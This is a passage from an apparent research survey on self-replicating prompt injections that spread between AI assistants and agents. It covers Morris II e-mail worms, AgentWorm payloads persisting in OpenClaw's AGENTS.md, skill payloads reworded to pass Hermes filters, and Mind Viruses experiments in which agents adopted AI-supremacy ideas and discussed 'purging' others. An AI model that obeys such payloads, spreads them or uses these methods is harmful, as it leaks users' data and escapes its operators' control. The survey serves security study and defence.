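Using the average n can underestimate R when a few hosts have far more connections than the rest. In the e-mail example, people had 30 correspondents each and R was 0.54. Suppose instead that 90 of every 100 people have 10 correspondents and the other 10 have 210, which keeps the average at 30. The ten well-connected people now account for 70% of all connections, so if people receive mail from as many others as they write to, 70% of new hosts belong to them. The average new host then has 150 correspondents, which raises R to 2.7. Most payloads that start with an ordinary employee still fail to spread, but the few that reach a well-connected colleague can spread widely.

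Spread was similarly uneven in the larger simulations of *Share-Borne AI Virus*, each with thirty people and their assistants. Hosts from the first fifteen time steps produced 1.3 to 2.1 new hosts on average, depending on the model, while 53% of all hosts produced none. The most prolific fifth of hosts caused 69% of the transmissions. One assistant running Kimi-K2.6 produced 19 new hosts, and without it that model's early R would fall from 2.1 to about 1.4. In the paper's smaller simulations, the shape of the sharing network did not predict how far the payload spread, but those networks were random and lacked pronounced hubs, so they could not have shown much effect from network shape.

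When many people use the same model, their assistants fail on the same payloads. An average obedience of 0.1 may mean that every assistant obeys one time in ten, or that one payload in ten works on every assistant and the rest work on none. In the second case, R in the template example would be 18 for one payload in ten and zero for the rest. The average is still 1.8, but the attacker can try ten wordings, and a defender who tests only a few may see none succeed. Wu and colleagues warn that shared prompts and common model versions can cluster failures in this way.

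For a mixture of models, a matrix replaces the single product. Each entry is the number of new hosts running one model that a host running the same or another model produces. R, the growth per generation, is the matrix's largest eigenvalue. Suppose half the assistants in the e-mail example obey the payload 20% of the time and the other half never do. If everyone writes to everyone, R stays at 0.54. But if one department has bought the weaker assistant and its staff write only to one another, R in that department is 1.08 and the payload can spread there.

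Repeated exposure raises the odds of infection, but by less than it would if every attempt had the same chance of success as the first. At that constant rate, three attempts on GLM-5 would have raised Zhang and colleagues' success rate from 48% to 86%, but they reached 56%. For Kimi-K2.5, the same calculation predicts 53%, and they reached 40%. Evidently, some assistants that refuse once keep refusing. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, one assistant read six files that carried the payload without becoming infected, whereas 90% of the hosts infected through another assistant's file were infected by the first such file they read. This weakens the AgentWorm projection, which assumes that every cycle is a new chance of infection and that almost every assistant is eventually infected. If some never are, the long-run shares in the table are too high.

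Finally, a provider that retrains its model or adds an effective warning can reduce obedience for all its customers on the same day, and so push R below 1. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) spread ideas through small teams of coding agents. An idea about AI supremacy took hold among agents running DeepSeek V3.2 or Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. A brief warning in the system prompt made agents nearly immune, although Zhang and colleagues found warnings much less effective against AgentWorm.

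An update can also make a model more obedient, and old copies that sit unread or ineffective in shared files may then begin to work. Attackers can search for a new wording after an update. The search for a payload that spread between assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna took 4,002 trial runs and about $200 in fees for that model. Any value of a is therefore specific to a payload and a model version, and may soon be out of date.

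### What only field data can supply

Laboratory tests can measure a and c for a given payload, but n and e depend on how people work. Zhang and colleagues assumed five contacts per cycle, and Lee and Tiwari arranged one conversation per turn. The larger simulations in *Share-Borne AI Virus* used schedules designed so that outbreaks would neither die out nor trivially reach everyone. Their early R above 1 is therefore partly a result of the design and is weak evidence of R in a real office.

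Wu and colleagues therefore treat R as a quantity to estimate for each deployment, and they caution against inferring it from a test of a single step. Estimating R for a real company would require logs that show how often assistants read text written by other people's assistants, how much of that text they copy into new messages and files, and how soon somebody deletes it. The phishing e-mails that Barracuda reported in October 2026 show that attackers are sending hidden instructions, but they provide no values for these quantities.

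R also does not measure how fast an instruction spreads. With an R of 1.8, the fifth generation of about 19 hosts appears within a working week if assistants open the template every day, and after five months if they open it once a month. The simulations count turns, cycles and scheduled steps, so a security team cannot use them to estimate how many days it would have to react.

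## Laboratory tests of spread through e-mail and agent messages

Most measurements of payloads that spread by message come from mailboxes and agent teams that researchers built themselves. The earliest experiment described here tested Morris II, a worm named after the first internet worm, which was released in 1988. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, wrote their own e-mail assistant and ran the victims as virtual machines on their laptops, because attacking a commercial assistant might have released a worm. The assistant's language models included the commercial models GPT-4 and Gemini Pro.

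### A payload that waits in the mailbox

The assistant stored every e-mail its user sent or received. When a new one arrived, it retrieved the most similar stored messages before the model wrote a reply.

Suppose Marta uses this assistant and an attacker e-mails her a payload. The assistant's reply goes back to the attacker, so it doesn't spread the payload to anyone new, but his message stays in the store. When Tomas later writes to Marta, the assistant searches the store for background and retrieves the attacker's message. The model then writes Tomas a reply that contains the payload and private details from Marta's other e-mails, and Tomas's assistant stores it. Cohen and colleagues call this spread passive, because a stored payload does nothing until a new e-mail triggers a search that finds it.

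The payload had three parts: a jailbreak (text that overcomes a model's trained refusals), an instruction to copy the whole payload into the reply, and the harmful task of listing the e-mail addresses, phone numbers and postal addresses in the retrieved mail. Cohen and colleagues consider only the jailbreak difficult to write, and note that people share jailbreaks on public forums.

The researchers tested the payload on 50 real messages from the academic account of one of them, half sent and half received. They used each received message in turn as the new e-mail and replaced it in the store with the payload, so the store always held 50 messages. They varied how many of these the assistant added to the input. A reply counted as a success only if it contained an exact copy of the payload's instructions and at least one genuine private detail. This rule may understate the danger, because an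 altered copy might also have worked.

The table shows the results for Gemini Pro. The third column is a calculation of how often a search that picked messages at random would have found the payload.

| Messages added to the input | Payload retrieved | Retrieved by random picking | Success once retrieved | New e-mails per successful copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–15 | 5–10% | 10–30% | 100% | 10–20 |
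| 20–30 | 20–60% | 40–60% | 40–80% | 2–5 |
| 35–50 | 65–100% | 70–100% | 0–30% | about 10 |

As the assistant adds more messages to the model's input, it is more likely to include the payload, but the model copies the payload less reliably. The attacker therefore does best when the assistant adds a medium number of messages. Even then, an estimate of two to five e-mails per copy looks optimistic. If the retrieval rate rose steadily as the copying rate fell, multiplying the two would give roughly 16 to 24%, or one copy for every four to six e-mails.

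GPT-4 also copied the payload perfectly when the assistant retrieved ten or fewer messages. For larger inputs, the paper gives two conflicting success rates for the same sizes, 30–50% and 0–30%, so a closer comparison with Gemini is not possible. The payload's position among the retrieved messages did not affect GPT-4's success, but it did affect Gemini's when there were 30 or more messages.

The search retrieved the payload no more often than random selection would have. Retrieval rates were high mainly because the mailbox was very small and the assistant read a large share of it.

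### An image that gets itself forwarded

In the 2024 paper, Cohen and colleagues also tested an active route that needs no search. The assistant used the model to label each new e-mail as spam, as one to answer or as one to forward, and then acted on the label. The researchers took a real sales e-mail from the drone maker DJI, which the model had labelled as spam. After they altered the attached image almost imperceptibly, the model labelled the e-mail as one to forward. The assistant would then send it to contacts the model picked from recent mail.

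The mail program forwards the image unchanged, so the model never has to write out the payload and copying errors are rare. This makes c close to 1 in the formula for R.

However, this attack requires much more knowledge of the target. The researchers used the internal workings of LLaVA, an open model that reads both text and images, to calculate the changes to the image. They also needed the assistant's code to learn which label would trigger forwarding. An attacker cannot see the internal workings of a closed model, although an image made for one model may also work on another.

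Cohen and colleagues measured which contacts the model chose, using eight recent e-mails in varying order over 80 runs. The model picked contacts from the first three positions less than 34% of the time and those from the last five more than half the time. They did not measure the spread itself, because they reasoned that forwarding guarantees it. But an e-mail can reach a contact without creating a new host, since the recipient's assistant may use another model on which the altered image has no effect.

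### Twenty simulated colleagues

A later revision of the paper leaves out the image and examines the retrieval route in more depth. Cohen and colleagues took 100 messages from the mailbox of each of 20 employees of Enron, the American energy company whose internal e-mail became public after its collapse. They added one payload to each mailbox and had Gemini 1.5 Flash answer an e-mail, expand a draft, and write a new e-mail from a subject line, with 1,000 trials of each task.

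When the assistant added 20 messages to the input, about one in five replies and expanded drafts contained both the payload and private data. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the worm would reach a new client with every fifth e-mail. Picking 20 of the 100 messages at random would again have retrieved the payload about as often as the search did. New e-mails written from a subject line contained both less often. The message carrying the payload opened with a Wikipedia paragraph about Enron, and the subject lines did not contain the company's name.

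When the assistant retrieved 70% of the mailbox, the search found the message 77% of the time if it opened with the Enron paragraph, but only 20% of the time if the same payload followed a friendly greeting. An attacker who knows what a company writes about can therefore nearly quadruple the chance that the search finds the message, without changing the payload.

The result also depended on the embedding model, which turns each message into a list of numbers so that the search software can compare messages by meaning. When the assistant retrieved 60% of the mailbox, the search found the payload 57% of the time with Google's embedding model and 20% of the time with the smallest of the four other models. A company could therefore change its exposure by switching embedding models, probably without knowing it.

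To test longer chains, the researchers put the 20 employees in 50 random orders. In each order, the first employee's assistant was given the payload in its input and wrote an e-mail, the second employee's assistant received the result, and so on through all 20. The researchers placed the payload in the input themselves at every step, so the test measured whether the assistants copied the payload and followed its instructions, but not whether they would have retrieved it.

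More than 90% of attempts succeeded up to the eleventh hop. By the twentieth, the success rate had fallen to 40–80%, depending on how many other messages the input contained. Cohen and colleagues attribute the fall to the randomness in how models generate text. Randomness alone would produce fairly steady losses, so another cause may have contributed, such as the extra material that each host adds to the message.

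In a further test with an input of ten messages, Claude 3.5 Sonnet still copied the payload nearly every time at the twentieth hop, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate had fallen to 64%. If that figure is the share of chains still intact, Gemini copied the payload successfully about 98% of the time at each hop.

The stolen data was less reliable than the copies. With ten messages in the input, 26% of the e-mail addresses that Gemini 1.5 Flash listed did not appear in them, and with a hundred messages, 37% did not. The model often invented an address from a colleague's name. The attacker would not have received the genuine addresses either, because the assistant's software sets the recipients of an e-mail and the payload influences only the text. Cohen and colleagues therefore describe the aim as embarrassing users by sending their private details to their own correspondents.

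### What counts as a new host

Cohen and colleagues call the worm "zero-click", meaning that the recipient doesn't have to open an attachment or follow a link. Matsuoka notes that the assistant must still store the message, retrieve it and process it automatically. Some assistants only suggest a reply, and a user who reads the suggestion will see a block of odd instructions and a list of private details. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that such a user could stop the worm, but argue that a system should not depend on its users to make up for its weaknesses.

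They count a client as a host as soon as its store contains the payload, even if no model has followed it yet. Under a stricter definition, which requires a host to act on the payload, Tomas's assistant becomes a host only when a later search finds the message and the model follows it. The rate of one new client per five e-mails therefore measures how often the payload reaches new mailboxes, and many of those copies may never have any effect.

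The same caution applies to the paper's peer-reviewed successor. *Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, 2025) renames the worm RAGworm and reports that each client compromises 20 new ones within one to three days. Compromising 20 clients would take at least 100 e-mails at the earlier rate of one success in five, or 33 to 100 a day. A busy office worker might send and receive that many, but probably not with 20 different people whose assistants all store the mail.

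Other researchers have repeated the attack on Falcon3, an open model released in December 2024, and concluded that it still works on newer systems (*Responsible Development of Offensive AI*, 2025). The original result is therefore unlikely to be specific to the first models tested. However, Falcon3 is almost two years old, and developers have since trained newer models specifically to resist injections.

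### Agents that never see outside text

Agents inside a single application may also pass work to one another. For example, one reads a document, another summarises it and a third writes the answer. Only the first receives text directly from outside the application. Lee and Tiwari, who also ran the simulated town described above, tested whether a payload could reach the others.

The researchers built chains of agents that all ran either GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 Turbo. The first agent opened an e-mail, PDF or web page containing the payload, and later agents had roles such as strategist, editor and writer. They combined 120 user requests with three kinds of attack (scams, false content and links to malware), which gave 360 pairs. An attack succeeded if the last agent gave the user the harmful output without revealing the payload, so the payload included an instruction for the last agent not to copy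 it.

Data theft required more cooperation between agents because no single agent had all the necessary access. The document reader had to pass on the payload, a second agent had to add records from a database, and a third had to write code that would send those records out.

To find out what copying contributed, Lee and Tiwari also tested a payload that did not copy itself. It made the first agent state a harmful command, which the second agent received as part of its input. They ran both payloads in a setup where every agent saw the complete message history and in one where each agent saw only part of what earlier agents had written.

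When agents shared the complete message history, the payload sometimes didn't need to copy itself. In tests of scams, false content and malware, the self-copying payload did 14% better than the simpler one on GPT-4o and 209% better on GPT-3.5 Turbo. In data theft, the self-copying payload did better with three agents, but the simpler one did 8% better on average with more agents. Every agent could read the harmful command in the shared history, so having to copy a long text only gave each agent another chance to make a mistake. Thread poisoning in a shared Slack channel works in much the same way.

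When agents saw only part of the message history, the self-copying payload succeeded about 20% less often, because a single agent that failed to pass it on stopped the spread. The simpler payload rarely got past the second agent, which made it almost useless for data theft. Lee and Tiwari conclude that only self-copying works at scale in this arrangement. Hiding messages from agents that don't need them gives some protection, but far less against self-copying payloads than against simpler ones.

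GPT-3.5 Turbo resisted the attacks better overall than the more capable GPT-4o, partly because it often damaged the payload while copying it or failed to act at all. Attacks on GPT-4o more often failed because the model ignored the payload, which accounted for 66% of its failed self-copying attacks, against 9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Lee and Tiwari write as if these were shares of all attacks, but the figures come from a breakdown of failures, and only that reading fits the higher overall success rate of attacks on GPT-4o. A more capable model can thus lower a, the chance of obedience, and raise c, the chance of a working copy, and the effect on R depends on which changes more.

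The experiment is two years old and used simple chains with documents written for the test. Lee and Tiwari's preliminary trials on Claude suggested similar weaknesses, but the cost kept them from completing the trials. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) covers a wider range of attacks. It describes 14 ways to attack a system of six agents and reports that injections succeeded 31.2% of the time before the researchers added defences. That average combines four categories of attack, so it does not measure how often a payload copies itself from one agent to the next. It does suggest that messages between agents remain a practical route for attackers in 2026.

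### OpenAI's examples from simulated work

OpenAI found self-copying injections in June 2026, while training GPT-5.6 against its automated attacker GPT-Red, and published examples on 25 September. According to OpenAI, GPT-Red sends a prompt, observes how the model responds and tries again. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026) describes simulated settings in which GPT-Red practised, including web browsing, e-mail, calendars and code editing. When an attack worked, GPT-Red tried different versions to find the most effective one for each setting.

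According to *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), from the Chinese trade publication CBINEWS, OpenAI's tests of self-copying injections had the additional goal of making the model repeat the injection in an output that others could see. The tests focused mainly on tasks with connectors to applications such as e-mail and calendars. Because self-copying was a set goal, the examples show that an attacker who wants a self-copying injection can find one, but they are no evidence that ordinary injections start to copy themselves unprompted.

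The e-mail example is the training-session reply described earlier. The injection contained a harmless task, to write only in Spanish, and an order to quote the message in full, presented as a technical requirement of the scheduling system. The reply went back to the address the injection came from, so it reached nobody new. The injection would have spread only if the thread had included other recipients or somebody had forwarded it.

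In the second example, the user asked for an Excel workbook based on a set of data and told the model not to ask follow-up questions, which removed an obvious opportunity for it to check with the user. The data contained a false system warning that led the model to delete the report and write the complete attack into a file. If a colleague's assistant later opened the file, it would read the injection, but the example did not go beyond the first assistant.

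In the third example, an agent worked with messages on Slack, the workplace chat service. The injection led it through a series of seemingly relevant messages that gradually drew it away from the user's task. The agent retrieved further instructions, sent a marker word to specified recipients and finally forwarded the injected message. OpenAI calls this a "multi-hop" injection, but the hops are successive items that one agent reads, not hosts that the payload passed through.

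In the e-mail and file examples, the victim was GPT-5.4-mini and the attacker was a GPT-Red-style model also based on GPT-5.4-mini. In the Slack example, the victim was GPT-5.5, and another GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, found the attack. GPT-5.6 and later models may respond differently, and OpenAI expects future models to resist such injections better because their training will include them.

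The tests all took place in simulated environments. A model could ask to send an e-mail, but the software returned an invented result and sent nothing. According to CBINEWS, OpenAI had seen no sign of such injections in real incidents. Antipov also mentions code comments as a place where injections can copy themselves.

Examples of this kind prove that a model can fail, but they don't show how often it does. An automated attacker may make thousands of attempts and discard those that don't work. Estimating a or c would require repeated trials of the same injection, with the failures counted. The examples also don't include a second agent that reads the copy and obeys it, which is the minimum for a chain.

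### How the new examples differ from Morris II

CBINEWS quotes OpenAI as saying that it found instances in which its GPT models were vulnerable to an AI version of a worm attack, which it calls "self-replicating prompt injections". News coverage can make this sound like the discovery of the first AI worm, but neither OpenAI's name for the attack nor its new finding about these models implies that nobody had made an injection copy itself before.

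Cohen and colleagues sent their paper to OpenAI in 2024. According to TechRadar's *Researchers create AI "worms" able to spread between systems*, an OpenAI spokesperson told the magazine Wired that the researchers seemed to have found a way to exploit prompt-injection weaknesses through unfiltered input. OpenAI claims to have discovered one new type of attack with GPT-Red, but it differs from the one in Cohen's paper. In the GPT-Red attack, the attacker inserts a false entry into the notes a model makes while reasoning.

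Morris II and the new examples differ most in how the payload gets the model to comply. Cohen and colleagues used an overt jailbreak that assigned the model a new role, and developers can train their models to recognise such text. The e-mail in OpenAI's example contained an everyday request to quote a message when replying to it, and a model that refused all such requests would be a poor e-mail assistant.

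The agents in OpenAI's tests could also do more on their own than the model in Morris II, which wrote a text or chose a label that ordinary software then acted on. They could read, delete, write and send, so a single injection could combine several actions, as in the file and Slack examples. OpenAI's attackers also searched for their payloads automatically, whereas Cohen and colleagues wrote theirs by hand.

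The older experiments, however, tested spread over more steps. Cohen and colleagues passed a payload through twenty simulated mailboxes, and Lee and Tiwari passed one through a chain of agents. OpenAI's examples show that newer models can still make the first copy. Together, these results don't show that a payload could pass through twenty mailboxes run by GPT-5.5, because none of the experiments tested that.

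### What simulated inboxes can and cannot show

A simulated inbox is well suited to testing what a model does once the payload is in its input. Researchers can repeat the same task a thousand times, change one setting and see whether the model copies the text more or less faithfully. They can rerun the test after an update. The test exposes no private mail, and a payload that spreads better than expected does no harm. In this simulated setting, the experiments show that self-copying is feasible and that it depends strongly on the model and on how much other text the model reads.

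These tests are much weaker evidence of how often an assistant would read the payload. Suppose a mailbox holds 10,000 messages and the assistant adds 20 to its input. If the payload ranks no better than a random message, the search will find it once in 500 e-mails, compared with once in five in the Enron test. A skilled attacker could raise this rate by writing about a subject that comes up every day, and search software that favours recent messages would raise it further for the first few days. The true rate could therefore be many times higher than one in 500, but it can't be estimated from such small mailboxes.

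The size of the mailbox hardly matters if the user asks the assistant to answer the attacker's message, as in OpenAI's example. But then the reply goes mainly to the attacker, and spread depends mainly on how many other people are on the thread. A simulation can include any number of them, so finding out how often strangers' messages end up in threads with several colleagues requires real mail.

The simulations also left out human users. Cohen and colleagues scored each e-mail as the model wrote it, without a user who might delete a strange paragraph or decide not to send the message. The Enron employees wrote their e-mails about two decades before such assistants existed, and the researchers ordered the chain at random instead of following who actually wrote to whom.

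Each chain in these experiments ran on a single model, so the results don't show whether a payload tuned for one company's assistant would also work on another's. Testing this would take two accounts with different providers and a payload that has to work on both.

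## Laboratory tests of spread through shared files and stored memory

In the Morris II experiments, the payload stayed in a mailbox until a search happened to find it. Some newer agents keep notes and instructions in files that their software loads at the start of every session, so a payload in one of these files is loaded each time without a search. In 2026, three groups of researchers tested whether such payloads also spread from agent to agent.

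### Files that load with every session

OpenClaw is a program that people install on their own computers and connect to a language model of their choice. The agent can run commands, browse the web and edit files, and its owner talks to it through a messaging service such as WhatsApp or Slack. The model retains nothing between sessions, so OpenClaw keeps what it needs in a folder of plain text files. One of them, SOUL.md, describes the agent's personality and values. Another, AGENTS.md, is an operating manual that includes steps to carry out at the start of each session. Other files hold memories, and each add-on, called a skill, has its own instructions.

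When a session begins, the software copies these files into the system prompt, the instructions at the top of the model's input. Zhang, Wei and colleagues point out in *ClawWorm* (2026), the first version of the AgentWorm paper, that the software doesn't check who wrote the files or whether anyone has changed them. The agent can also edit the files, which is how it learns new routines.

Injected text can therefore gain authority it didn't have when it arrived. Suppose a stranger in a group chat tells Marta's agent to add a step to its start-up routine. If the agent complies even once and writes the step into AGENTS.md, every later session loads it with the system instructions, which the model is trained to prioritize over everything else. Nothing in the file shows that the step came from a stranger rather than from Marta.

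Such a file, like a chatbot's long-term memory, normally serves only one agent, so a copy must still reach the next agent another way, such as in a chat message.

### How AgentWorm takes over an agent

The first of the three attacks, on OpenClaw in March 2026, has three phases. In the first, persistence, a host approaches another agent in a shared channel and tries to get it to add the payload to both the start-up steps and the group-chat rules in its AGENTS.md file. In the second, execution, the agent carries out the harmful task as part of its start-up routine at the next session. In the third, propagation, the altered chat rules make the agent attach the payload to its own messages, where other agents see it.

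The payload can reach the new agent in three ways. The host may share a link to a web page that contains it, recommend a skill whose set-up instructions call for the change to AGENTS.md, or write out the whole payload in the chat.

Zhang and colleagues ran several unmodified OpenClaw agents on one machine, each with its own files, and connected them through a simulated chat channel. They tested three harmful tasks: collecting details about the computer, wasting processing power and model fees, and fetching new instructions from an address the attacker controls. The early version covered four models, with 50 trials for every combination of route, task and model, for a total of 1,800 trials. In each trial the host could make up to three attempts, each with up to eight conversational turns.

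A trial succeeded only if all three phases did: the payload was in AGENTS.md, the harmful task ran after a restart, and the agent included the payload in its answer to an ordinary message in a new channel. Overall, 64.5% of trials succeeded.

| Route | Minimax-M2.5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GLM-5 | Kimi-K2.5 | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | 66% | 73% | 39% | 37% | 54% |
| Skill | 91% | 89% | 90% | 53% | 81% |
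| Chat message | 96% | 71% | 39% | 31% | 59% |

The latest version of the paper adds a fifth model, Nemotron-3-Super, which brings the total to 2,250 trials. The success rate is now 63% overall and 82% for the skill route, so the main result has hardly changed.

Meeting the third condition shows that an agent sent out a copy, but not that any other agent accepted it. An agent can also spread the payload without running the harmful task. Kimi-K2.5 sent out the payload in 55% of trials but completed all three phases in only 40%. In about 15% of trials, then, it spread the payload without running the task, often because the model refused the command after the restart. An operator who watches only for harmful commands would miss such agents, which Zhang and colleagues call "asymptomatic carriers" on their project page.

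In all 90 further trials, the payload was still in AGENTS.md after five restarts. The harmful task ran again after 78 to 90% of restarts, depending on the route. Zhang and colleagues conclude that agents never correct the infection themselves. But their default model was Minimax-M2.5, the most compliant of the four, and they don't mention using another for this test. A more resistant model may well behave differently. When Papadopoulos and colleagues placed a self-copying payload in the SOUL.md of an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agent deleted the text and warned the agent it was talking to.

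### Why written copies wear down

Zhang and colleagues also tested longer chains, in which each host could pass the payload to a fresh agent, for up to five hops. Chains lasted 4.8 hops on average when hosts recommended a skill, 4.1 when they shared a link and 3.0 when they wrote the payload out.

Links and skills deliver the attacker's original text, but a host that writes out the payload tends to rephrase it. Rephrasing softens the tone and makes the instructions about what to change vaguer. The next host receives only this weaker version and may weaken it further.

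The payload included a precaution against copying errors. The host asked the new agent to paste back what it had written, then compared that text with its own copy. This can catch an error made in passing the text from one agent to the next, but not errors already in the host's copy.

The figures are roughly consistent with written messages degrading a little at each hop. If every hop had succeeded at the average rate for written messages, 74%, chains would have lasted 2.2 hops instead of the measured 3.0, so early hops must have succeeded more often than late ones. But the web route shows a similar gap, with 3.3 hops expected and 4.1 measured, even though a link does not degrade. Something else must also contribute, perhaps the way the paper averages its rates.

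### Why skills stayed the weak route

Attacks on GLM-5 succeeded in 90% of trials when the payload came in a skill and in 39% when it came from a web page. Both preserve the payload equally well, so exact copying does not fully explain the success of skills. An agent normally installs a skill by following its set-up instructions, so an order to change AGENTS.md probably seems less out of place there than on a web page recommended in a chat. ClawHub, the public marketplace for OpenClaw skills, automatically scans them for malware but does not require anyone to review what their instructions would make an agent do.

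The test made this route easier than it would be in practice, because Zhang and colleagues installed the malicious skills beforehand. Their 81% therefore leaves out cases where an agent would have declined to install one.

They also adapted the skill to Hermes Agent, a similar program from Nous Research. Hermes checks new skills against more than 65 rules, and it blocked the original payloads every time. Reworded payloads got through because the rules match patterns in the text, not its meaning. Hermes also loads a skill's full instructions only when a conversation calls for them, so a task hidden there may not run for a long time, or at all. Despite these obstacles, the attack succeeded in 57% of 60 trials with Minimax-M2.5, compared with 91% for the skill route on OpenClaw.

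### Tracing a file to the prompt

An attacker using this method must first know which of an agent's files reach the model. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, May 2026) describes a program that finds these files automatically. The program reads the agent's source code and builds a graph showing which functions call one another, where they read and write files, and where they assemble the model's input. It then traces the data from each file through the code. If a function only checks that a file is valid and reports yes or no, the file can't carry a payload to the model. The program lists a file as a possible carrier if its text can end up in the model's input.

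The program then ranks the carriers, mainly by where in the input their text appears. The ranking also depends on whether the software loads the file automatically, whether it summarises the text first, and how many agents share the file. The program found 31 carriers in three open-source agent frameworks. Text from 26 of them enters the user prompt, which normally holds the user's request, and text from the other five enters the system prompt. Zha and Wang are withholding the frameworks' names while the developers work on repairs, so outsiders cannot yet check the list.

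They describe the attack as a sequence of three events, in which ≺ means "comes before":

W(f) ≺ R(f) ≺ A

First, an agent saves attacker-influenced text to a file. Later, the software reads that file into the model's input. The agent then takes a risky action, such as messaging other agents or changing its own settings. Each step is also part of normal operation, so a rule that checks one action at a time will not detect the attack.

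From this, Zha and Wang conclude that reading can be more dangerous than writing. An attacker's text begins to affect a language model's decisions when the model reads it. Security engineers usually consider writing more dangerous, because a program that can only read a file cannot damage it. Still, the conclusion goes further than Zha and Wang's results. When they took away one agent's permission to write files, the payload could no longer persist, although the agent could still pass it on in messages. The danger requires both the write and the read and, as their own formula indicates, depends on their order.

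### Three hops between different frameworks

Zha and Wang chose a heartbeat file for their attack, which is a list of pending tasks that the software checks at set intervals so that the agent can start work without waiting for a message. Unlike AgentWorm, which spreads when an agent has a reason to post in a channel, a payload in a heartbeat file gets a new chance to spread at every interval, even when no one is writing. Zha and Wang estimate that with a short interval, the payload could spread to every agent within reach in minutes, but their paper gives no measured times to support that estimate.

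Starting from one message, the payload spread without human help within each of the three frameworks and also between frameworks. A host running on one framework posted to a shared channel, and an agent built on another framework read the post, saved the payload in its own files and continued the chain. Nobody adapted the payload to the second framework. Zha and Wang describe all these chains as three hops long because they count infected agents, including the one that the attacker's message reached first. Each chain had two transfers from one host to the next.

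This comes closer than the e-mail experiments to showing that a payload can cross from one company's assistant to another's, but it is not conclusive because the paper doesn't state which models the agents in the mixed chain used. The paper reports that each chain succeeded, but not how many attempts failed.

A payload can also gain capabilities when it spreads to a new host. In one test, a host that could only edit files and send messages passed the payload to an agent that could run commands, and that agent ran the attacker's command. In another, a host sent its own system instructions and working files to an outside channel.

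### User prompt or system prompt

Zha and Wang found that agents obeyed payloads more often when the carrier was in the user prompt than when it was in the system prompt, even though developers train models to put system instructions first. They suggest that models learn to treat the user's words as orders to carry out now, and system instructions more as background. Their second explanation is that the user prompt comes immediately before the model's answer, and models tend to give recent text more weight.

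The finding fits the work of Ye and colleagues, in which a hidden command succeeded far more often when the model registered it as user text. But the paper reports compliance only as "high" and "lower", with no figures. The comparison also mixes position with content, because the user-prompt carriers include task lists, which are meant to be carried out, while the system-prompt carriers describe the agent's identity or policies. A command may work better in a task list simply because it appears among other instructions. Testing this would require putting the same file text in both positions.

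*Mind Viruses* found that payloads spread best in SOUL.md, which goes into the system prompt. This result and Zha and Wang's can both be true, despite the apparent contradiction, because Papadopoulos and colleagues compared SOUL.md with files that load only when the agent opens them. In terms of the formula for R, they mainly measured whether an agent reads the text, while Zha and Wang measured whether it obeys text it has read. Together, the results suggest that a task list that loads automatically would be a particularly good carrier.

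### Six agents on one coding project

In a study published in August 2026, Papadopoulos and colleagues call an idea or goal a "mind virus" if it leads an agent to pass it on. Their payloads work mostly by open persuasion, whereas AgentWorm is disguised as a routine change of settings. To find persuasive wording automatically, the researchers had a language model rewrite a pool of candidates and used the versions that spread best in the next round.

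The first experiment used a team of six agents with 30 turns each. One began with the payload in its system prompt and could only send messages. The other five took programming tasks from a queue, worked in a common folder and kept private memory files. At the end, they received a message that they were about to lose their context and had one more turn to write down what was important. A language model then judged these notes, and an agent counted as a host only if its notes clearly argued for the idea in the payload. This measures what an agent would carry into its next session, but not whether it would then convince anyone.

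The payloads promoted either a harmless cause (the welfare of whales or of AI systems) or a harmful one (the dominance of one country or of AI over humans). The harmless causes generally spread on every model. The main exception was DeepSeek V3.2, which failed to record the AI welfare idea in its memory, apparently because it lacked the skill. Whether the harmful causes spread depended on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 adopted the whale welfare cause but rejected AI dominance over humans, which Gemini 3 Flash accepted.

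The hosts changed their work. A team running Claude Haiku 4.5 started writing software to translate whale calls. Gemini agents that had accepted AI supremacy wrote a script to insert the text into other files in the common folder, and some discussed how to "purge" agents that had not joined. They seldom went further. They sent a request over the network in only one of 20 trials, and it went to an internal service of the cloud platform that hosted the test. The script is an example of self-replication between agents through shared content, a combination missing from the surveyed cases. However, the experiment did not distinguish between agents that got the idea from a file and those that got it from a message.

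In a second arrangement, the first host could write to only one other agent, which could write to the rest. Far fewer agents became hosts, because the payload usually stopped at the second hop. The search had selected payloads in teams where the first host could reach every other agent directly, so it had not favoured those that also worked when passed on by another agent.

### A chain of agents with nothing but their files

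The second experiment tested this ability. Two agents exchanged messages for up to ten turns each. Afterwards, each kept the files on its own simulated computer but not the conversation. These files included a SOUL.md that started with OpenClaw's default text. The agents that had become hosts then met new agents. The researchers kept the number of meetings in each generation constant and divided the meetings among the current hosts, because a successful payload would otherwise have produced more hosts than they could simulate.

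Papadopoulos and colleagues note that the number of hosts will tend to grow if each host meets more than 1/p other agents, where p is the share of meetings that produce a new host. This is equivalent to R > 1, since R here is the number of meetings per host multiplied by p.

Besides ideas, they tested four payloads that made the agent take actions. The mildest created a file advertising a cryptocurrency. Another secretly changed how the computer marked a programmer's files, a third deleted files from the user's home directory, and the fourth ran an installation script from an unknown source. All four spread on both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. After a small drop at the second hop, the rate of new infections stayed almost level.

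Most of the spread went through SOUL.md. Of the agents that became hosts, 88% had the payload in that file and 12% had it only in other files. Hosts with the payload in SOUL.md infected the next agent in 55% of meetings, compared with 17% for the other hosts. Most of the difference arose because the other hosts often didn't bring up the payload. They failed to do so in 68% of meetings, because their system prompt contained no reminder, compared with 23% for hosts with the payload in SOUL.md. When hosts did try to spread it, those with the payload in SOUL.md succeeded about 71% of the time and the others about 55%.

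Together, these figures mean that roughly half of all meetings with a host produced another host. At that rate, the number of hosts would grow if each one met, on average, only slightly more than two agents without the payload. The researchers had optimised the payloads, and the agents mostly had nothing else to do, so this rate is closer to an upper limit than to an estimate for agents at work.

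Payloads spread less well through agents that had tasks. These agents often noticed the files of an unfinished project, went back to work and forgot the payload. Agents with an empty SOUL.md, the file that describes an agent's personality, were easier to infect than those with the default text, but a detailed personality gave no reliable protection. An agent playing a pirate wrote in pirate language throughout and still installed the unknown program and saved the payload. When the prompt described the meeting as part of a social network, agents trusted the messages less and the payloads spread much less.

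### Whether stronger models resist

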